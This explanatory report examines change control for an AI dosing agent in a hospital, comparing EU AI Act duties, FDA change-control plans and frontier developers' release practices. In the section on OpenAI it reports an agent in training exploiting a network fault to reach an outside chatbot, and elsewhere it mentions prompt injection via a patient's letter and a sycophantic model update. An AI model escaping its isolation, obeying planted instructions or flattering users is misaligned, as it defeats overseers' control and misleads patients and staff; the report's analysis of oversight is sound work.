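A company can also classify every update correctly and still end up with a very different product. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of small changes adds up to a substantial modification, though it notes this would add to the compliance burden. The hospital would have only a modest amount of extra work, because it already compares each candidate with the version it first approved.

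The hospital should also apply separation of duties to the classification. The engineer who wants to release an update can propose a category, but the pharmacy's safety lead should decide it and record the reason. An auditor can then compare the reason with what happened after the release.

### When the model's provider makes the change

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The hospital assembled the agent from its own prompt, software and tools, so the hospital, rather than the company behind the endpoint, is probably the agent's provider. That company, called the model company from here on, supplies a component.

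Suppose the model company replaces the weights without telling anyone, and dose errors rise. The hospital is now running a substantially modified system and needs a new conformity assessment, but doesn't know it. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the hospital might argue that the duty falls on the model company. That argument looks weak, because the model company altered its own general-purpose product and may not know that the hospital's agent exists. CERRE treats the relationship between changes to a model and the high-risk systems built on it as an open question.

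Article 25(4) of the Act requires the two sides to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the hospital needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added suppliers of AI models to this paragraph by name and made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the paragraph does not mention notice of changes. According to CERRE, the Act largely does not address how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

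Medical device rules are more explicit. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Under that standard, a manufacturer's purchasing information includes, where applicable, the supplier's written agreement to notify the manufacturer before any change that affects whether the product still meets the purchase requirements. The hospital could copy this clause into its contract, but the clause should cover every change to the weights, serving software, filters and routing, because otherwise the supplier would decide which changes affect the hospital. If a single hospital lacks the bargaining power to get these terms, it can buy through a larger group or run an open-weight model that nobody else can update.

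Suppose instead that the hospital did not build an agent but bought a general office assistant, and pharmacists start using it to draft doses as a matter of policy. If this new use makes the assistant a high-risk system, Article 25 makes the hospital its provider, because the hospital changed the assistant's purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and CERRE finds it unclear which paragraph prevails when a product with this restriction becomes part of a high-risk one.

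Model companies also test new versions by sending them a random share of live requests. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research, which the Act largely exempts, or as use of a modified system, which it doesn't. The risk to a patient whose order the trial version drafts is the same either way, so the hospital's contract should exclude its account from these trials. Before the first ward receives an update, the hospital should decide whether it needs a new approval.

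## Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan sets out which future changes a manufacturer may release without a new application and how it must test each one. A regulator approves the plan together with the product. The US Congress gave the FDA power to authorise such plans in December 2022. The agency's current advice on AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts and six worked examples that the 2024 text contains. The advice isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can be breaking the law.

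### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it later so that it gives fewer false alarms.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. For the monitor, false alarms must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same change.

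The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep test data away from the developers. It says which parts of the model retraining may alter and what will trigger retraining. It sets the measures, pass marks and statistical methods in advance, and requires the new version to be compared with both the original and the current version. This guards against bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates that each seem acceptable. The protocol also describes how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and roll the update back if necessary.

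The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. Suppose the manufacturer also plans to support a new brand of sensor. Retraining and the new sensor might each lower sensitivity by one point, and either loss could be acceptable alone but not combined with the other.

### Which changes qualify

Three kinds of change may qualify: retraining on new data to improve performance, adding inputs or compatible equipment, and using the device in a specific group within the population the FDA has already approved. Each must keep the device within its intended use.

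| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | More smartphones, if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Images from heat cameras, or results given directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes; more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs |

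A change on the approved list can still need a new submission. For example, a manufacturer might retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but have to establish the correct answers by a method other than the one in its protocol. The FDA would require a new submission because the manufacturer could no longer provide the evidence the agency had agreed to accept.

### Failed tests and notice to users

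If a change misses its pass marks, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may retest only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty test server. This exception needs scrutiny because the company that wants to release the update also decides what caused the failure. Lowering the pass marks afterwards changes the plan, which generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that releases a failed change anyway risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

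The FDA recommends that the label state that the device contains machine learning, has an authorised plan, and may perform differently after an update. When a change goes live, the label should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. The manufacturer can leave out trade secrets. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new label before an update, or to refuse the update, but does not recommend that they offer either option. A hospital that wants to run its own tests before an update needs a contract that gives it the right to do so.

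### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. If both counts are right and the 794 devices include those 168, only 15 of the other 626 had plans. The studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently, but both found that most devices had no plan.

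*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, arrangements for notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. The study concerns public reporting, so the missing parts may exist in confidential files, which hospitals can't read. Among plans that described how users would hear of a change, only 30 per cent relied on writing to users directly, while 70 per cent relied on the label or instructions, which a pharmacist is unlikely to reread if the software has been working.

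Dabek and colleagues could not identify what deters manufacturers from obtaining plans. Inexperience does not seem to be the obstacle, since both new and established companies had obtained them.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, updated the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original version. Several of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA.

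The first version used only the scan. The second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the first version when those details are missing. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. The plan required the second version to meet the original pass marks and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the first.

The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one. Its sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so it passed. Its specificity also passed, at 88.0 per cent compared with 86.6 per cent for the old version. The data establish that the new version is unlikely to be much worse, but not that it is better.

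A ten-point margin is wide for software that originally detected 41 per cent of cases, because an update could lose several points and still pass. IMVARIA also reused the patients from its original approval study, which makes the comparison fair. But if every future update is tested on the same 300 patients, developers will gradually learn what works on them.

### The European allowance

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. For other systems, a provider can rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

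*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. The FDA asks for specific changes and the criteria each must meet, and its staff review them. Under the Act, most providers of the systems listed in Annex III assess themselves. Such a provider could write "periodic improvements to the model", approve that description itself and treat almost any update as planned. This is less of a risk for medical devices, because an outside body assesses most of those classed as high-risk.

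Regulators may come to agree on the details of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published principles for agencies that want to adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A plan for the hospital agent

The hospital could write a plan like this for its agent.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
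| Allowed change | A newer dated version of the same provider's model |
| Ruled out | Any access that the approved permission policy refuses; any reduction in what the hospital logs, how long it keeps entries or who can check them; removal of the pharmacist's check; use for children |
| Fixed test set | 3,000 cases, each from a different adult inpatient, which the engineers never see |
| Error limits | No tenfold dose error; 95 per cent confidence that the share of drafts needing edits is less than two points above that of the first approved version |
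| Extra check | 500 cases from the past month, which a pharmacist reviews for new kinds of error |
| Failure | The hospital records the result and keeps the old version, or drafts by hand if the provider has retired it |
| Release | One ward for a week, then the others; any tenfold dose error sends the ward back to the old version |
| Notice | Pharmacists receive the results and known weaknesses beforehand, and each draft shows the model version |
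| Combined effect | Once a year, the safety lead compares the current agent with the first approved version |

A version that passes the limit on tenfold errors has a true rate below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but the limit can also reject good versions. A version that makes such an error once in 5,000 drafts would fail about 45 per cent of the time. If the hospital instead tested about 4,750 cases and permitted one error, it would have the same confidence, and that version would fail only a quarter of the time. The hospital has to choose between these rules before testing.

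The limit on edits allows for some chance variation. If the old and new versions differ on 10 per cent of the 3,000 cases, the new version can still pass with about 30 more drafts needing edits than the old one.

Engineers may want to reword the prompt after a failure and try again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the hospital should adjust the prompt on other cases first, then run the fixed test set once per version. A reworded prompt also needs its own change request, because the plan covers only changes to the model.

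If US device law applied to the agent, the FDA would have to authorise the plan, and might well refuse. The FDA expects a protocol to cover training data and retraining, which the model company does not disclose. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says the August 2025 guidance does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The hospital could reply that its limits restrict the replacement, but it would be asking the FDA to accept results instead of an explanation of how the model changed.

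### The opposite policy: locking the system

The European Union is considering stricter rules for medicine factories in Annex 22, a draft addition to its guide on good manufacturing practice. As European Pharmaceutical Review explains, the draft covers static models, whose parameters stay fixed in use. A factory could replace a static model through change control, but the model could not learn from the production line. The draft also states that factories should not use generative AI, including language models, for critical tasks, although it allows language models for non-critical ones. A similar rule for hospitals would bar the agent from drafting doses even if nobody ever updated it.

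Annex 22 is not yet in force. In February, the EU's medicines regulator, EMA (2026), reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and said it expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on named technologies, and that EMA was reassessing the exclusion of generative AI and had scheduled a workshop for the summer. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the text as a consultation draft.

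The case for locking runs as follows:

1. Test results are evidence about the version that the testers examined.
2. Nobody can tell from a change to a learned model everything that the change will affect.
3. Manufacturers test an update less thoroughly than they tested the original.
4. So the approved version has better evidence behind it than any successor.
5. Where failure could kill a patient, staff should use the version with the best evidence.

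Updates can have unpredictable effects, as the negative flips in routine model updates show. Many updates are also tested less thoroughly than first versions, but they need not be. IMVARIA tested its second version on the same 300 cases as the first, and a regulator can refuse any plan that requires less testing.

The argument for locking also leaves out the conditions in which the model was tested. The testers examined one version on that year's patients, drugs and guidelines. When those change, a locked model is working in untested conditions, and the evidence for it weakens even though its files are identical. The argument's premise is therefore also a reason not to lock a system for long.

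Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen developed the case against locking in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). They used the term "update problem" for the choice between approving one fixed version and approving a system that adapts. In the case against locking, a locked model makes more errors over time because medical practice changes and the model can't adapt. A full review of each replacement takes months, during which patients are exposed to those errors and attackers can exploit known weaknesses. If this delay harms more patients than bad updates would, regulators should let manufacturers update without a new review each time.

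Medical practice changes, as when a hospital switches antibiotics because bacteria have become resistant. How far a locked agent falls behind depends on what the hospital locks. If it froze the whole baseline, the agent would keep proposing drugs that the manufacturer had withdrawn. If it froze only the weights and kept updating the drug list, it would avoid much of this lag, but not all, because the model also relies on what it learned in training.

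A slow decline is also easy to miss. *AEGIS* notes that gradual degradation isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. A locked model therefore needs as much monitoring as one that is updated.

The security argument applies most strongly to fixes that alter the model, because an ordinary patch that only strengthens cybersecurity already needs no new FDA submission. Suppose attackers discover wording that makes the agent obey instructions hidden in a patient's letter, and the provider retrains the model to resist it. The retraining could also affect doses, so the hospital can't treat it as a security patch. It has to leave the weakness in place, accept a model it hasn't fully tested, or stop using the agent until testing is complete. Releasing a fix quickly can also cause harm, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' computers in 2024.

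The least certain step is whether delay does more harm than bad updates. In simulations, Feng and colleagues' stricter policies prevented bio-creep and still let improvements through. But the simulated patients mostly stayed the same, whereas the case against locking assumes that practice changes. A hospital could collect better evidence by running its locked agent and a newer version side by side for a year.

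Babic and his co-authors wanted regulators to put less weight on plans for future changes and more on continuous monitoring of how a system performs. *The need for a system view* (2020), by the same four authors, argued that regulators should assess the whole system, including its users, as well as the product. For the hospital, this means measuring both the errors in the drafts and the errors that reach patients after the pharmacist's check.

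Later writers mostly look for a compromise. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* suggests letting a device learn in a low-risk setting, then freezing it until the next planned version. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay useful improvements. A plan with manual updates amounts to a series of locked versions, so the two policies differ mainly in who has to approve the next version, and when.

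### Plans for changes that nobody can foresee

The FDA's worked examples are devices with narrow tasks, such as finding a misplaced tube. A new language model may change the agent's arithmetic, wording and use of tools at once, and nobody could list those changes in advance. The hospital's plan avoids this problem by specifying the results the model must achieve rather than the changes inside it.

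This approach can work when the job is narrow, even if the model has many other uses. The hospital's agent drafts orders for adult inpatients, and pharmacists can describe bad orders and collect typical cases. A general office assistant that answers emails, summarises meetings and writes code has no comparable list of failures, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. A plan for such an assistant could cover a new operating system or a faster server, but the hospital would have little basis for approving a new model in advance.

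Even for a narrow job, error limits cover only the errors that somebody thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update. In the FDA's monitor example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, but nurses might notice the earlier alarms and start relying on them anyway.

The hospital can also limit changes in behaviour that aren't errors. It could measure how many parts of a patient's record the agent reads, how long its explanations are and how often it leaves a dose blank. If a new version moves any of these outside a set range, the plan no longer applies and the update goes to a full review, even if every dose is correct. These limits would catch a model that behaves in an unfamiliar way, provided the behaviour affects something the hospital measures.

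The agent's memory needs separate treatment because its notes are automatic changes that differ between hospitals. The FDA is willing to consider such changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. The hospital could write its existing review rules for notes into the plan as those boundaries.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI in devices. It asked for comments on a discussion paper in August 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) explains. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include AI developers, supports this approach. A wrong dose is serious whichever model drafts it,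 but the pharmacist's check keeps the agent from acting independently. A new model that stays within the error limits leaves both factors roughly unchanged. Letting the agent submit orders would make it far more independent, so the hospital's plan rules that out however well the new model performs.

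## Change control at frontier AI developers

The hospital can plan for new model versions, but the model company decides what goes into each one, how to test it and whom to tell. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have published more about these decisions since the silent changes of 2025 and 2026. They designed most of their safeguards to stop a model from helping with a large-scale attack or escaping human control. An update could satisfy those safeguards and still double the hospital's dosing errors.

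### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for a model. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model first trains in isolated systems with no internet connection. OpenAI's staff then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to customers. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

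The review before staff use includes tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour. One test replays recorded tasks from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. OpenAI also limits use of a new model before more staff can run it as a coding agent. Before public release, it runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from staff use.

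The middle stage has already proved useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited staff use, failed in new ways that existing tests had not revealed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it learned. The hospital tries updates on one ward first for the same reason. However, coding sessions at an AI company provide little evidence about how an updated model will handle morphine doses.

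OpenAI wants to base these decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and feedback. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each gain in capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

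Only OpenAI employees decide which safeguards to adopt. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior leadership accepts or rejects its advice. A board committee oversees both. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it promised and may lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign also says that much of the relevant information isn't public, so its criticism is hard to confirm or refute.

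The reviews take place between stages, which is a more basic limitation for customers. If OpenAI changes the prompt, router or filters of a model already on sale, the model stays in the same stage, so this rule alone does not require a review. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also changed a model that customers were already using.

OpenAI's monitoring system now automatically stops a research job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and an order to stop a job halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The response was much slower on 20 September, when an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

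### Anthropic's checks on prompts

After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised broader tests and built software that makes changes to the system prompt easier to review and audit. It also instructed its coding agents to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were written for. Engineers will keep removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect.

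This last method can miss faults that involve more than one line. Anthropic said the length limit that harmed Claude Code did so "in combination with other prompt changes". If either of two lines is enough to cause a fault, removing only one leaves the fault in place, so both lines look harmless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal the fault, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs. Even the single-line checks require 51 versions of the prompt, or about 150,000 runs if each version needs the 2,940 trials it takes to detect a three-point drop. That is affordable for a developer but probably not for a hospital.

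Anthropic reserves gradual release and soak periods for changes that "could trade off against intelligence". This rule only helps if engineers recognise such a change. The engineers who made the March change that deleted the model's reasoning did not expect it to affect quality, so they might not have applied the rule to it.

Anthropic also tested its automatic code reviewer on the edits that introduced that bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A developer should therefore treat the reviewing model's version as a configuration item too. However, one known bug is weak evidence, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

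### What customers can read

Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps. In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where readers can compare versions line by line. These prompts are for the companies' own products. The hospital writes its own prompt and reaches the model through its own software, so the published prompts wouldn't show whether its endpoint had a new filter or hidden instruction. Readers also can't confirm that the servers load the published text.

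OpenAI publishes dated versions, with notes on what changed, of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A revision shows what the company intends, but models already in use may not follow the new text, and a model's behaviour can change without any revision.

System cards come closer to a record of changes. The Astra card, first published on 3 September 2026, has a dated log of later edits. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run. A hospital that chose Astra for those scores would have relied on wrong figures for up to 19 days. The log entry gives the cause but not the old and new values side by side.

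The cards are a poor way to track a model over time. OpenAI warns that an older model's comparison score may come from a later version than the one it tested at launch, and that its graders and test data change too. If a model's score falls from one card to the next, a reader can't tell whether the model got worse or the test got harder. OpenAI also discloses in the Astra card that it can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as high-risk, so two customers who request the same version can meet different limits.

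Providers usually announce when they will retire a model. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for public models. Collecting 3,000 drafts from the replacement on one ward could take 50 of those days. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, but the hospital can't roll back to a model that nobody serves. Retirement notices also don't cover changes to the serving software before the retirement date.

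### Duties in Europe and California

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for these models. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company applies the code.

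OpenAI keeps a report on each covered model. It reassesses the risks and updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting them. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months. It can skip that update if

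- the model's capabilities have not materially changed
- it plans to release a more capable model within a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run a lighter set of tests to decide whether the report needs updating or the model needs more safeguards. The company making the change judges how significant the change is, as with a substantial modification under the AI Act.

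These duties concern systemic risk, which OpenAI defines as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If new weights made the hospital's agent misplace a decimal point once in 1,000 drafts, patients could die, but the error would fall into none of these categories.

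California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a company weakens its own rules, though possibly not until a month later. The law also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Many developers had already made similar promises voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the timing of repeat evaluations and a procedure for updating the policy among the recurring elements.

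### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

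The companies agreed on deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

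The auditors may not look at the changes that concern the hospital. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the four layers that Mascellino lists gives customers a right to read the auditor's report or be told about an update. An auditor could still help customers by checking whether each release in a sample has an approval dated before it, as the hospital's own comparison program does.

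### The certified cycle and developers' practice

| Step for a certified system | What developers do | What a customer lacks or can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Record an exact baseline | Sell dated model versions | A hash of the weights, and any record of the filters and serving software |
| Analyse the impact | OpenAI writes down why it accepts the risks and what could undermine that judgement | Analysis of the customer's own task |
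| Test before release | OpenAI blocks staff use until a model passes alignment tests; Anthropic tests each Claude Code prompt change | Whether the tests used the same configuration that customers receive |
| Get independent approval | OpenAI's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | An approver outside the company |
| Release in stages | OpenAI starts with staff; Anthropic releases some changes gradually | Which stage the customer's account is in |
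| Tell those affected | Publish system cards, app prompts and retirement dates | Notice of every change to routing, filters and serving software |
| Verify and keep records | Monitor models; Anthropic has tools for auditing prompt changes | Access to the records, and attestation of what is running |
| Roll back | Restore an earlier version after a bad update | The power to keep or restore a version that the provider withdraws |

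In its impact analysis, OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The hospital should do the same, because these conditions give later reviewers something specific to check. The hospital's own list of limits, such as the pharmacist's check, serves this purpose.

The biggest gap is in who approves a release. A certification body for smart cards can refuse to extend a certificate to a new version, and an aviation authority can refuse a major change. Under the accord, an auditor checks the company's controls, but the company still decides what to release.

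Independent assessors embedded in the company can fill part of the verification gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes. Embedded assessors can examine systems that customers cannot access. But their assessment provides little evidence about a later update unless someone has checked what the update changed.

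### Reasons for not announcing every change

Developers have a security reason for keeping quiet about filters, because an exact description of a new filter helps people evade it. This justifies withholding the description, but it is a weaker reason to conceal the change itself. Attackers can send the same borderline requests every day and notice when the answers change, much as outside researchers track endpoints for a few dollars a year. A notice giving the time of the change, the affected model and the kind of request would help the hospital more than it would help attackers.

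Trade secrets are a similar case. A rival could learn a lot from a description of new training data, but almost nothing from a hash of the weights. Frequent notices might still reveal how often a provider retrains a model or that it has switched to cheaper hardware, so the provider could send them to customers under a confidentiality agreement. For public documents, SB 53 offers a precedent. It lets developers redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

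The number of changes is the hardest objection to answer. A large provider may adjust its servers every day, and most adjustments make no difference. If the hospital ran its 3,000 test cases after each one, it would run more than a million a year, and pharmacists would soon ignore the notices. Abraham and Bucknall's graded proposal partly answers this objection. The hospital's software could read the provider's log of changes and run a few dozen cases after a server change and the full set after a model change.

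A provider could also offer high-assurance customers an endpoint that it changes only once a month, apart from urgent security fixes, and charge more for it. The hospital would then need 36,000 runs a year and would know when to do them. The provider would have to run old serving software for longer, and the hospital would wait longer for improvements. Neither arrangement covers changes the provider doesn't know it has made, like the compiler bug behind Claude's errors in 2025, so the hospital would still have to run its own tests between notices.
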